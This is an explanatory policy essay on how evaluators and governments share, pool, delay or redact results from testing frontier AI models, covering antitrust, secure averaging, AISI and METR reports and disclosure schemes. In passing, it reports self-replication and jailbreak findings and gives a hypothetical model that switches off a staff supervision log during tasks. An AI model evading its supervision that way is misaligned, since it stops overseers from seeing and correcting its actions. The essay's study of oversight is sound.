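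The Justice Department withdrew these statements on 3 February 2023. Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Withdraws Policy Statements That Defined Limited Safe Harbor for Information Sharing* notes that lawyers had used them well beyond health care. The department's *Justice Department Withdraws Outdated Enforcement Policy Statements* called them "overly permissive" on information sharing and said the department would judge conduct case by case. The FTC later withdrew them too, according to the American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*. In December 2024, the authorities also withdrew their general guidelines on competitor collaboration. The FTC and the Justice Department have since asked for comments on possible new guidance, with comments due by 24 April 2026.

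Agri Stats collected detailed data from competing chicken, pork and turkey processors and sold them reports on each other. The US government's complaint, published in the Federal Register as *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), calls the reports "loosely anonymized" and alleges that processors could use them to forecast their rivals' plans. In 2009, the head of Sanderson Farms told investors that he had seen a lot of information from Agri Stats and that nobody was going to increase production. Processors also noticed when a competitor was missing from the list of participants, and one asked Agri Stats when a rival would be back.

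The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains the proposed settlement with Agri Stats. Statistics covering at least half of the sales in a market segment need at least three contributors, none with more than 70% of the data. The data must be at least 45 days old on average, or 90 days old if it reflects production decisions. Agri Stats can no longer report how many companies contributed, who they were or how they ranked. A subsidiary that reports prices must have at least five contributors for any new product category, none with more than half of the sales.

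The four developers would meet the settlement's numerical limits but not the old health-care ones. Meeting the settlement's limits wouldn't make their pool legal, because the settlement covers only one company and the department says that even averages can harm competition. The government's economist estimated that pork prices fell by up to 14.7% when processors stopped taking part in Agri Stats. This is evidence that badly anonymised data can change how competitors behave, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of a single mean, since many of the reports contained company-level figures and rankings.

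A capability pool could have a similar effect. When D learns that its rivals average 12.7 hours, it may decide to launch later. People worried about safety might be pleased, but an antitrust official could see a company that had used its rivals' data to compete less hard. Publishing the figure would probably help, since one of the main complaints about Agri Stats was that it refused to sell its reports to the processors' customers.

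Antitrust law remains unsettled for AI developers. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says that a 2014 policy on sharing cyber-threat information is a useful model but doesn't necessarily cover coordination on AI capabilities or release dates. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division has offered to meet any leading AI company that has a concern. But FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that two senators have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control and about cyber and biological threats. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was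 still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* whether companies needed clearer guidance.

A minimum of five is demanding when perhaps only five or six companies are near the front of the field. If exactly five took part, any one of them could stop publication by leaving. The evaluator could invite smaller developers to reach five, but a company whose only models are already on sale adds almost no protection, because anyone can look up its score and subtract it. An evaluator should count only the contributors whose scores are still secret when it publishes. By that measure, the pool of four shrinks to two once B and C have launched. The old limit on the age of data would also make the published figure less useful, because capability results become outdated so quickly.

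### Calculating a mean without seeing the scores

In the methods described so far, the evaluator sees every score, which a developer may dislike if the evaluator also works for its rivals. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without any of them showing its own data to anyone else.

A simple version works for the mean. Each developer splits its score into four random-looking numbers that add up to the score if you ignore the hundreds. For example, A splits its 10 into 37, 81, 55 and 37, which add up to 210. A keeps the first number and sends the other three to the other developers, one each. They do the same with their own scores.

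| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Held by D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A (10 hours) | 37 | 81 | 55 | 37 |
| From B (12 hours) | 64 | 5 | 90 | 53 |
| From C (16 hours) | 22 | 48 | 71 | 75 |
| From D (30 hours) | 9 | 70 | 20 | 31 |
| Subtotal, ignoring hundreds | 32 | 4 | 36 | 96 |

Each developer adds up the numbers it holds and announces the subtotal. The four subtotals add up to 168. Dropping the hundreds leaves 68, so the mean is 17. The developers must know beforehand that the total will be below 100; otherwise they would use larger numbers. A received 64 from B, but would have been just as likely to receive 64 if B's score had been 3 or 40.

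This protects the scores during the calculation but doesn't change the published mean. A knows that it scored 10 and that the mean is 17, so it can still work out that its rivals average 19.3. If B's and C's scores are public, A can also work out that D scored 30 hours. Better encryption can't prevent this, because A uses only the published mean and facts it already had.

Secure computation also doesn't help much when one evaluator has tested all four models, since that evaluator already knows the scores. It's more useful if each developer has a different evaluator or tests its own model. If developers test their own models, somebody needs to check the tests, because secure computation doesn't detect false scores before averaging them.

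To stop people from working backwards, the evaluator has to change the published figure. Differential privacy is a formal method for adding enough random noise that changing one contributor's score can have only a limited effect on the odds of any published figure. Suppose scores can range from 0 to 40 hours, so that one developer can move the mean of four by up to 10. If the odds may change by a factor of at most 2.7, a common setting, the standard method adds an average error of 10 hours. The evaluator could easily publish 7 or 27 instead of 17. With 100 contributors the average error would be only 0.4 hours, so the method is much better suited to a census than to the AI industry.

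### The double-blind test of a Gemini model

Google DeepMind has tried a different kind of protection. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August that outside organisations had tested a Gemini model without seeing its weights and without Google seeing the test questions.

Normally one side has to take a risk. If the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's servers, the developer might train on them, even by accident, which would make later scores less meaningful. If the developer hands over the weights, it risks losing its most valuable property. Until now, developers have mostly dealt with this by promising in contracts not to keep the questions.

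In the pilot, both sides put their material into an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to see into. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the software that let each party submit its confidential material, approve what would run and then run it. AVERI, one of the outside evaluators, used unreleased questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried the idea in 2024 with a public model (GPT-2) and public biology questions, so no confidential material was at risk.

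The 2026 pilot protected the model's weights from the evaluators, and it protected the questions and the model's responses from Google. It didn't set out to keep the model's capabilities secret. The partners named the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model already on sale, and put their findings in a technical report. The pilot also involved only one developer, so there was nothing to pool.

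An evaluator could extend the method by running the same test on four developers' models in enclaves and releasing only the mean. The evaluator would then not know any individual score, even though it wrote the test. Each developer could still subtract its own score to work out the mean of the other three. The developers would also have to agree on where to run the enclaves. Google used its own cloud for the pilot, and its rivals might not want to put an unreleased model's weights there.

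## Pooled reports published so far

In 2023, the team that later became METR published some of its results without saying which model produced them. For those results, it reported only how many AI agents (models set up to carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) completed each task.

This format came up in the comments under Paul Christiano's post on sharing capability information. One commenter agreed with Christiano that people should understand what models can do, but worried that developers would compete for the best results on the team's tests to show that they had the most capable model. The commenter wasn't sure this would be bad but, in case it was, suggested publishing only the best performance on each task across all the models. The team replied that its counts already made models harder to compare.

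### Counts and best performances

The two formats hide different information. Suppose the evaluator tests two agents built on Company A's model (A1 and A2) and two built on Company B's (B1 and B2).

| Task | Agents that complete it | Published count | Published best performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, A2, B1, B2 | 4 | Completed |
| 2 | A1, A2, B1 | 3 | Completed |
| 3 | B1 | 1 | Completed |
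| 4 | A2 | 1 | Completed |
| 5 | None | 0 | Not completed |

The count gives readers everything the best performance does, because any count above 0 means at least one agent completed the task. It also shows how common the ability is. If a report gives only the best performance, tasks 1 and 3 look the same, although every agent can do task 1 and only one can do task 3.

Reporting only the best performance on each task protects companies from each other better than reporting a count of successes. On task 2, Company A knows that both of its own agents succeeded, so it can infer from a count of 3 that exactly one of B's did, but it learns nothing about B from "Completed". On task 3, however, where A's agents failed, A learns from either format that B can do something it can't, which is probably what A would most like to know.

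Combining the best performances on each task can also make AI look more capable than it is. Together, the agents can do four of the five tasks, but no single agent can do more than three. This matters most if the tasks are steps in one plan, such as an agent getting money, renting a computer and copying itself onto it.

Under either format, a developer could still announce that the best performance was its own, so the commenter's proposal would also have required the companies to promise not to. The choice of format mattered little at the time because, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, nobody formally expected the early tests to inform decisions about deployment.

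### The UK's anonymous charts

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) is a much larger exercise. By the time it came out, the institute had tested more than 30 advanced AI systems over two years. It had mostly shared the results within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, published on 18 December 2025, gives the report's aims as building trust and improving public understanding. The institute didn't label the models or companies in its own results, and wrote that it wasn't trying to compare them.

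Most of the charts plot each model's score as a separate point, placed by the date of the model's first release, with a line that tracks the best score so far. They don't average different models together, so this is closer to removing the names than to combining the results.

A best-so-far line shows the best result up to each date. Because release dates are public, a reader can look up who released a model around the time the line jumps. For example, the AI Security Institute dates the first success on an expert-level hacking task to the second quarter of 2025. OpenAI released o3 that April and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, so a reader who can place a point in the right month has few candidates left. Some charts also mark whether a model's weights are public and whether it is a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering.

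For some models released before 2025, the institute tested a later version but plotted the original release date, so a reader matching results to models by release date could identify the right model but the wrong version. The institute notes that this may make progress look slower than it was.

One chart probably reveals more about the developers' identities than the others do. It covers six developers, labeled Provider A to Provider F, and compares how well their models resist attacks with how they score on GPQA, a public set of hard science questions. Developers often publish their GPQA scores, so readers may be able to identify a model by its score. All of a developer's models share a letter, so anyone who identifies one model also learns who developed the others with that letter.

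The institute partly avoided the problem with best performances on separate tasks. It reported the top score at each of four stages of self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers:

- 80% for obtaining the model's weights
- 84% for obtaining computing power
- 46% for copying itself there
- 70% for keeping its access.

These scores may come from different models. If they were independent chances of success, a model with all of these scores would complete the whole sequence about 22% of the time, and none of the tested models could do better. The institute also showed separate results for the five models, labelled A to E, so readers can check how far each one falls short of this combined model.

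Most of the charts in the Trends Report include only models with a release date, so the report mainly protects developers from being compared with each other. It is little evidence of whether they would let an evaluator pool results on models that aren't publicly known. The newest dated results are from the third quarter of 2025, so they were between 79 and 170 days old when they were published. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, the length would have grown by a factor of 1.25 to 1.6 by the time the results were published. The growth may have been larger, since AISI later found that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

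The institute also publishes results that name the model. In 2026, it described GPT-5.5 as the second model to solve one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. If it plots the same results in a later Trends Report without naming the model, many readers will recognise them.

### METR's industry-wide report

METR has gone further than the institute by pooling findings about internal models. Its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes a plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals, instead of one model at a time, and to combine these assessments into public reports on the industry. METR wanted to find out whether the leading companies together posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of their AI. It said the project could use about $5 million in 2026.

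The first round covered February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information such as how their staff used them, according to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026). METR wrote a private report for each company and a public report of more than 300 pages on its findings across all four, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements.

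This arrangement means the report's release date isn't tied to any model launch. To judge misalignment risks, METR thinks periodic assessments are much more promising than testing a single model at launch.

METR published the report on 19 May, 49 days after the end of the period it covered and 107 days after the start. If capabilities double every four months, by then they were 1.3 to 1.8 times what they had been during that period. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview six weeks earlier, so the public had the company's own account of one big advance before it had METR's report.

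The main findings are about the industry as a whole. For example, METR found that where progress is easy to check, agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. Its progress report attributes this to agents at "AI companies" and not to any one of the four companies. A government official can learn from the report roughly how capable the companies' internal models are, but not which company each model belongs to.

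The companies can learn more, because each can compare its private report with the public one. If a company learns from its private report that its agents can't complete projects of this kind, it knows that at least one of its three rivals has agents that can. This is similar to how a contributor to a mean can subtract its own result to learn about the others.

METR has produced only one of these industry-wide reports so far. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise for August to October 2026, but that one assessed only Anthropic. METR's latest proposals are also written for one developer at a time.

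The table compares the three cases.

| | Task counts (2023) | Trends Report (2025) | METR's industry-wide report (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | OpenAI and Anthropic | More than 30 systems, with six developers in one chart | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI |
| What it combined | Agents' successes on each task | Mostly separate scores, with a line for the best so far | Findings about internal models |
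| Names | Left out of the counts | Left out of the institute's own results | Companies named as participants, but main findings about the industry |
| Delay | Published after both companies' models were on sale | 79 to 170 days for the newest dated results | 49 to 107 days |
| What readers could still work out | Every agent's result, if all or none completed a task | Often the likely model, from its release date | For a contributor, that some rival can do what its own agents can't |

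### Who answers for a shared finding

When METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report, it was clear which company had to reply. If a finding is about agents at AI companies in general, each of the four companies can tell a journalist that it mostly concerns the others. The Belfer Center study looked only at findings about an identifiable model or developer, and it found a visible response to only about one in seven of the serious ones. Pooled findings would presumably get responses even less often.

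METR's private reports help with this, because each company at least knows what METR found in its own case. But outsiders can't tell whether the company acted on the findings. (California's anonymised incident reports will have the same weakness.) An evaluator could go back after six months and publish how many of the four companies had fixed a problem. If three had, the fourth would be under some pressure, especially if the other three then said they had fixed theirs.

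Careful companies also lose something, since they share the blame for a problem they may not have.

### The weakest company

For dangerous capabilities, the public mostly needs to know about the strongest model, but for safeguards it needs to know about the weakest, because a criminal can choose whichever model is easiest to misuse. Suppose an expert needs five hours to get past each of three companies' safeguards and ten minutes to get past a fourth's. The mean is nearly four hours, but a criminal who chose the fourth company's model would need only ten minutes.

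The AI Security Institute reported separate results for two unnamed providers instead of a mean. Its experts took 30 minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a method of getting round a model's safeguards that works for many harmful requests) for a recent model from "Provider 1", and about ten times as long for a model from "Provider 2". Readers therefore know that some leading models are much easier to misuse than others, but neither a business choosing between the two providers nor a legislator who wants to question the one with weaker safeguards can tell which is which.

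Publishing the name would also help attackers, which is a good reason to tell the developer first but a weaker reason to withhold the name permanently. The institute found that basic, widely accessible jailbreaks still work on some systems, so an attacker could find the vulnerable systems by trying a few of these jailbreaks on each system.

### Waiting for the slowest contributor

If every contributor has to review a pooled report before it comes out, the report has to wait for the slowest one. Suppose each company's review is equally likely to take any time up to 30 days. On average, one company's review takes 15 days, but the slowest of four takes 24. One company might also object to a passage the others have approved, and all of them would then have to review the rewritten passage.

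Reviews of this kind may not explain much of the wait for METR's report, since writing 300 pages also takes time. An evaluator could avoid review delays by setting a publication date in advance and leaving out any company that hadn't finished its review. But a company with bad results could then keep them out of the report by not finishing.

### When a company leaves

A pooled average can mislead when a company leaves the pool, even if every published figure is correct. Suppose an evaluator measures how often four companies' agents break their instructions, and finds rates of 2%, 4%, 6% and 28%. The mean is 10%. If the company with the 28% rate leaves before the next report and nothing else changes, the mean falls to 4%, and the industry appears to have become much safer.

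If the list of members is public, readers can calculate that the missing company had 28%, so leaving would expose it. The company can leave unnoticed if the list is secret, and readers will wrongly believe that results improved. Publishing both exact figures and the list of members therefore gives the worst performer a reason to stay. It has much less reason to stay if the report uses only words, because readers would have no figures to subtract and the next report would just sound more reassuring.

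A company can also threaten to leave the pool to get softer wording, and the threat is more serious in a pool of four than in a pool of twenty. An agreement could reduce this problem by letting companies withdraw only before testing starts. The evaluator could also keep testing the models that a former member sells, as METR has done with DeepSeek's and Qwen's models without the companies' involvement, but it would lose access to the former member's internal models.

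A company's absence from a pooled report can look suspicious even when the reason is innocent. METR lists Amazon among the companies it has worked with to pilot frontier risk assessments, but Amazon isn't one of the four in the industry-wide report. A reader who compared the two lists might well suspect that Amazon withdrew, though nothing suggests that it did, and it may have joined a separate pilot.

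### Companies that won't be compared

The best reply to these objections is that some companies may contribute only if nobody compares them with their rivals. A pooled report on four companies could then be more useful than a named report on the two that would accept comparison.

METR's record gives this reply some support. None of the 15 evaluation reports on its list is about a model from Google or Meta, but both companies let it study their internal models for the pooled report. Half of the contributors had never appeared on the list, which is roughly what one would expect if pooling made companies more willing to take part. But METR hasn't said that anonymity persuaded Google or Meta, and they may have agreed for other reasons, such as growing pressure on AI companies to accept outside scrutiny.

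Companies can also have a legitimate reason to refuse comparison. A ranking could lead developers to compete by training their models to do well on tests of dangerous abilities, as the commenter worried in 2023.

The reply is much less convincing for OpenAI and Anthropic, since evaluators have already published many findings about their models by name. An evaluator could let each company choose between a named report and the pool. But if those two chose named reports, only Google and Meta would be left in the pool, and each could work out the other's results.

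## Telling governments, evaluators or other developers first

Publication gives everyone the result on the same day, so whoever picks the date must consider both how soon people who can act on the result must know and how soon everyone may know. Staged disclosure allows a separate date for each by telling a restricted group before the public.

In the case of the 20 March result, the office will finish drafting its rules on 20 April, and the developer plans to launch on 15 June. Publishing by 20 April would expose the developer's progress eight weeks early, and waiting until the launch would leave the office with old evidence. If the evaluator may brief the office on 27 March and publish on 15 June, the office has more than three weeks to use the result, and rivals learn of it no earlier than they would have anyway.

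Who benefits from a gap between private disclosure and publication depends on the result. If a model can break into common software, the gap protects the public because the software's maintainers can fix it before attackers know what to try. If the result is just a long time horizon, the gap mainly protects the developer's lead.

### From finder to coordinator to defender

A detailed plan for the United States, called Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities (CDDC), appeared in June 2024 and drew on interviews with 66 experts. It covers abilities that pose a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons. Its model is the practice by which security researchers report a software flaw privately before they announce it. It has four steps:

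1. A *finder* discovers the ability. This could be the developer, an outside evaluator such as METR, a government tester or an independent researcher.
2. The finder reports it to a *coordinator*, preferably a single office in the US government. Ideally, the law would require developers to report, while others could do so voluntarily, with legal protection for whistleblowers.
3. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and passes it to a working group for that kind of danger. The health department would lead on biological weapons and the cybersecurity agency, CISA, on hacking. The coordinator would itself look after dangers without an obvious owner, such as models that act autonomously.
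4. The *defenders* in the group check the finding and respond. Besides government agencies, they can include other AI companies, cloud providers and firms that make DNA to order. The most severe threats go to the President and the National Security Council.

The plan includes an imaginary case in which a developer finds, partway through training, that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. CISA confirms the finding, the developer tightens its security, and government agencies use the model to find flaws and get them patched. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and achieves very little with it.

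This works only if attackers don't know about the ability or have no access to a model that has it. Both conditions are temporary. In a second imaginary case, about a tool for designing viruses, many other groups could build something similar within 6 to 12 months, so the defenders have about that long to prepare.

The plan protects trade secrets mostly by keeping them out of the reports. A report would name the developer and the model, give the results of all its dangerous-capability tests and describe its safeguards. It would leave out the model's architecture, its training data and the techniques used to train and fine-tune it. Agencies would not collect or pass to companies any insights into how to achieve a capability. Any trade secrets that reached the coordinator would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

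The protection is incomplete, because reports would include how much computing power the developer used, on how many chips, for how long and where. A rival could learn a lot from that, so the coordinator would need very good security. It would also need enough experts. Under the plan, it would have 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. At the top of that range, each person would handle about 67 reports a year. That is manageable if most are routine, but three or four as hard to interpret as METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol could occupy someone for months.

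### What governments would see and rivals wouldn't

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving governments much more information. It divides what a developer knows into three categories and recommends who should receive each.

| Information | Governments | Other participating developers and independent experts |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment, such as architecture, training techniques and planned training runs | Yes | No |
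| Risks and harms, such as safety-test results, incidents and evidence of dangerous abilities | Yes | Yes |
| Mitigations, such as safeguards and security standards | Yes | Yes |

CDDC withholds the training method even from the government, whereas Kolt and colleagues would share it because they think officials need to understand the technology to judge its risks for themselves. Which is better depends on what the official has to do. An agency getting hospital software patched doesn't need the training method, but a regulator who wants to know whether the next model will be more dangerous probably needs the training plans.

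The scheme offers less protection from rivals than it appears to. Evidence of a dangerous ability belongs to the middle category, so if the March model had also done very well on hacking tests, the other participating developers would hear about it. Only developers that contribute information would receive any, which gives companies a reason to join, but these contributors are also the competitors best able to respond to what they learn.

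Kolt and colleagues suggest removing the developer's name from some of the reports sent to other developers and experts, while governments would still see it. They acknowledge that readers may be able to guess the name from the tests used. With only a handful of developers taking part, guessing would be about as easy as with a small pool.

The line between the categories is also blurry. In the scheme's biology examples, an evaluation of general scientific skills, including experimental design, goes only to governments, while an evaluation of whether the model can explain how to acquire a dangerous pathogen goes to everyone in the scheme. A test of how well a model fixes failed laboratory experiments could reasonably count as either, and a developer would prefer the category that goes only to governments.

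They leave the timing open. A report could be due a set number of days before deployment or when a model passes a threshold, and governments might receive it before other developers or at the same time. They also warn that a legal duty to disclose test results could discourage companies from testing thoroughly. To keep companies in a voluntary scheme, they suggest that each pay a deposit and get it back gradually for taking part in good faith.

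### Three tiers for biology tests

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 18 March 2025 it published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a scheme that sorts the contents of a single biological evaluation into three tiers according to who should see them.

| Tier | Who may see it | Example |
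|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Everyone | Whether the test suggests a medium, high or critical risk |
| 2. Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key vendors | A full description of how an attacker might use the model |
| 3. Private | The developer, the evaluator and, where appropriate, government agencies | How to make a particular model give out hazardous information |

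One test can therefore produce three reports. The public version might include a sample question with the virus's name removed. The trusted version might explain how the evaluators improved the model's performance. Many experts wanted to publish that information too, but there wasn't enough agreement in the Forum's discussions, so it stayed in the middle tier.

The tiers are only defaults, because what a test finds can change who should see the results. Evaluators would normally publish the name of the model they tested, but they should leave it out of the public report if the test uncovers a flaw that could significantly increase biological risks. Details of a flaw may go to a wider group after the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

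Some experts would also publish more detail when a developer claims its model *lacks* a dangerous ability. Outsiders need the detail to check the claim, and a model without the ability gives an attacker little help. When a model has crossed a threshold, researchers might publish only the overall level of risk.

Moving details from the public report to the trusted version is sensible for each report taken alone, but an unusually short report can reveal that a company is withholding something, just as an unusual silence can. A company could avoid this by publishing the same kind of short summary for every model and putting the rest in the trusted version, but the public would then get less evidence for the reassuring claims.

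### What the companies tell each other

Ten days after the tiers came out, the Forum announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information with each other. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks. Threats are attempts to steal or manipulate models. "Capabilities of concern" are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in hacking or biological weapons. The agreement therefore allows one company to warn the others about a confidential capability result.

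It is hard to tell whether any company has told other developers about a capability result first. In February 2026, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that FMF members had shared information covered by their sharing agreement. Its examples are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. None is a capability result, and the update doesn't give the number of reports or name the companies that sent them. Jailbreaks are much easier to share than capability results, because a company that warns its rivals about one reveals almost nothing about its next product.

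*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum's brief from May, adds that recipients may use shared information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving evaluations or safeguards. That rule makes sense for a file of jailbreaks, but it would be very hard to apply to the news that a rival's model has reached a certain capability level, because the people who heard it couldn't forget it when making their own plans.

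The forum comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders don't know how the companies enforce it, or whether they do. The commenter thinks companies might still share more through a private channel like this one because they would worry less about bad publicity.

The agreement also at first covered only the Forum's members, which don't include xAI or any Chinese developer. The Forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies and is looking into sharing with governments.

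### Sharing between governments

A government institute that tests a model before launch has to decide whether to share the results with its foreign counterparts. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers this question for the British and American institutes, which belong to an international network. She asks whether the information might contain a company's secrets, and whether it could advance capabilities or threaten national security if it leaked.

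Information that seems safe on both counts, such as standards for running evaluations, is a "No Brainer" to share. Information that is clearly risky on either count is "High Trust", and the institutes shouldn't share it with the whole network, though they might tell a close ally. They would decide case by case on information in the "Gray Area" between the two.

The result of a pre-launch test starts as "High Trust" and moves to the "Gray Area" once the model is out. Thurnherr gives two main reasons for waiting until then. A leak could help economic competitors, and companies that feared leaks might stop cooperating with the institute, which often can't compel them. A leak could also help rival countries catch up. The launch reduces both risks because competitors can then test the model themselves. She thinks the amount of detail still matters after launch, because a company may object if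 an institute shares some results without asking.

This protects the institutes' access, but it leaves most countries no better informed before a launch than the general public. If the March evaluator were the UK institute, officials in London could know in March, while officials in Singapore or Kenya would wait until at least June, and might never hear if the developer cancelled the launch. Thurnherr notes that her categories depend on circumstances that may not last. For example, if the institutes gained the power to demand information, they would have less need to keep the companies happy.

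The European Union relies on developers to report to it directly. Its AI Act puts legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and these developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the code requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets set criteria. California's law, by contrast, requires large developers to publish their frameworks.

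A framework is a general plan for testing models and responding to the results. Reading one in advance would help an official understand what should follow a bad result, if the plan is specific. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, taken mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%.

The companies also differ in what they promise to tell governments and the public about particular models. In the version of its framework that was scored, Anthropic committed to notifying a US government body if a model needed more than the basic level of protection. Google DeepMind stated only that it aimed to tell the authorities if a model reached a critical level and posed a material risk to public safety, and it didn't commit to publishing evaluation results. OpenAI promised to publish results for major launches, but its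 framework scored only 10% for sharing information with governments and other companies.

These scores measure what developers promise, which can differ from what they do. OpenAI scored 10%, but it showed the US government what GPT-5.6 Sol could do before launching it.

### More people, more leaks

Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If each organisation independently had a 2% chance of leaking a result, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% with ten recipients and 45% with thirty. A CDDC working group and its outside partners could easily include ten organisations. If the developer's shares are publicly traded, anyone who hears a result could also trade on it.

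Defenders can also reveal the secret by acting on it. If a dozen software companies rush out security fixes in the same week, attackers will suspect that somebody has found a new way to break in.

The best way to limit the damage from a leak is to send each recipient only what it needs. The office drafting rules could use a sentence saying that an unreleased model completes tasks about twice as long as any public model can, without the developer's name or the launch date. If that sentence leaked, rivals would learn that some developer had made a jump in capability, but they would learn much less than from the evaluator's full report. Kolt and colleagues would also let developers tell some parts of a government and not others.

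A short gap between private disclosure and publication also helps, because people have less time to leak the results. A leak does less damage when attackers can't get a model with the capability, as with Claude Mythos Preview, whose release was restricted.

None of this helps much with a recipe for misuse, which is dangerous in the wrong hands no matter how long it was kept secret. The Forum's third tier, which withholds that kind of detail from nearly everybody, seems right.

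### When a government does nothing, or helps itself

A government that hears first may not do anything. The Forum's brief warns that being able to receive reports doesn't guarantee the capacity to act on them. The Forum's director described something similar to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) says that many leading developers already had voluntary channels to the government, and that policymakers' awareness of where AI hacking abilities were heading had been "relatively low".

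Meserole would strengthen the existing channels, because building on trusted relationships is faster than starting new institutions. CDDC would do nearly the opposite and create a central office. Meserole's own evidence seems to favour a bigger change, since the existing channels hadn't kept policymakers informed. However, the officials companies brief are usually not the legislators who were surprised, and a new office might be just as bad at passing the news on. He also wants clearer rules on when the public can obtain information that companies volunteer to agencies, which is a fair request under either design.

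Publication doesn't guarantee action either. In the Belfer Center study, policymakers visibly took up few of the published findings. CDDC at least names an agency for each danger, so it is clear who is at fault if nothing happens. Kolt and colleagues would choose recipients that can keep information secure, understand it and act on it, and that have reason to act impartially. Telling an office that can secure and understand the information but meets neither of the other conditions adds some risk of a leak and may not achieve much.

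A government might also use a result for its own advantage. An agency that learns early that a model can find unknown flaws in software could want some of them left unpatched so that its spies can use them. CDDC suggests that the United States could give other countries a credible signal that it doesn't intend to turn such an ability into a weapon, but outsiders would find this hard to verify. A more practical safeguard is to tell the agency and the software's maintainers at the same time. The maintainers have strong reasons to fix the flaws, and the agency could then do little to stop them.

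Some of this advantage between governments is deliberate. One of Thurnherr's reasons for not sharing early results with the whole network is to protect the British and American lead. People in other countries may reasonably see that as a drawback, especially if the danger could affect them too.

### When private notice replaces public notice

A developer that has briefed a government may feel less pressure to publish, because it can tell critics that the proper authorities already know. Officials may also be content for the results to stay unpublished, since they have the information and the public isn't asking them what they plan to do about it. The confidential summaries that California and New York require for internal models carry the same risk of private disclosure replacing publication.

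The schemes do little to prevent it. CDDC aims to give defenders as much time as possible before the public hears, but sets no date for telling the public. The Forum's tiers suggest a time limit only for details of vulnerabilities. The Forum's brief also warns against any design in which sharing information voluntarily triggers a duty to report it formally, because companies would then share less. They probably would, but without such a duty, a company could keep using the voluntary channel for things it would rather not report.

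One argument for private notice is that the alternative before a launch is usually silence. The March evaluator's contract forbids it even to confirm that it is testing something, so a private briefing in April takes nothing away from the public. The briefing replaces publication only if the result stays private past the date it would otherwise have been published.

The agreement that permits the briefing should also set a date for publishing the result, such as "at launch or on 20 September, whichever comes first". The result is then published within six months of the test, even if the developer cancels the model in May. If the agreement required publication only "at launch", the cancellation would keep the result private for good.

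## Who decides what is removed before publication

The developer usually sees the evaluator's draft before publication, so a contract can promise publication by a set date and still leave readers with very little. This "review" can include four powers: correcting errors, redacting confidential material, approving the text and choosing the date. A developer may have only some of these powers, but it can use any of them to delay or hide a finding.

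### Four powers over one draft

Suppose the March evaluator sends the developer a draft on 27 March. Besides the result on software tasks, the draft reports the unwelcome finding that in 12 of 60 long tasks, the model switched off a log that staff use to supervise it.

The developer starts by correcting errors. It shows that the log crashed by itself in two of the 12 runs, so the true figure is 10 in 60. Evaluators should want these corrections, but they have to check each one, and a developer that sends them one at a time can delay publication by weeks. Five week-long rounds would move publication to 1 May, and the government office will have finished its draft by 20 April.

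Next, the developer removes the name of the log and the commands the model used, which might help an attacker and which most readers don't need. If it also removes "10 in 60", because the number and type of tasks might reveal how it trains its models, readers learn only that the model sometimes interfered with its supervision. They can't tell whether it did so in one run in six or one in a million.

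A developer with a right to approve the text can object even to sentences that are accurate and contain no secrets. It might ask the evaluator to change "switched off the log" to "did not always preserve logging", or withhold approval until the evaluator gives up.

A developer that controls the date can release the report uncut on 15 June, when most reporters who cover the company will be writing about its new product. It could also wait until it has replaced the model, then reply truthfully that the finding is about an old one.

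In practice, a right to redact confidential information gives a developer nearly as much control over a report on an internal model as a right to approve the text, because almost everything in such a report is confidential.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

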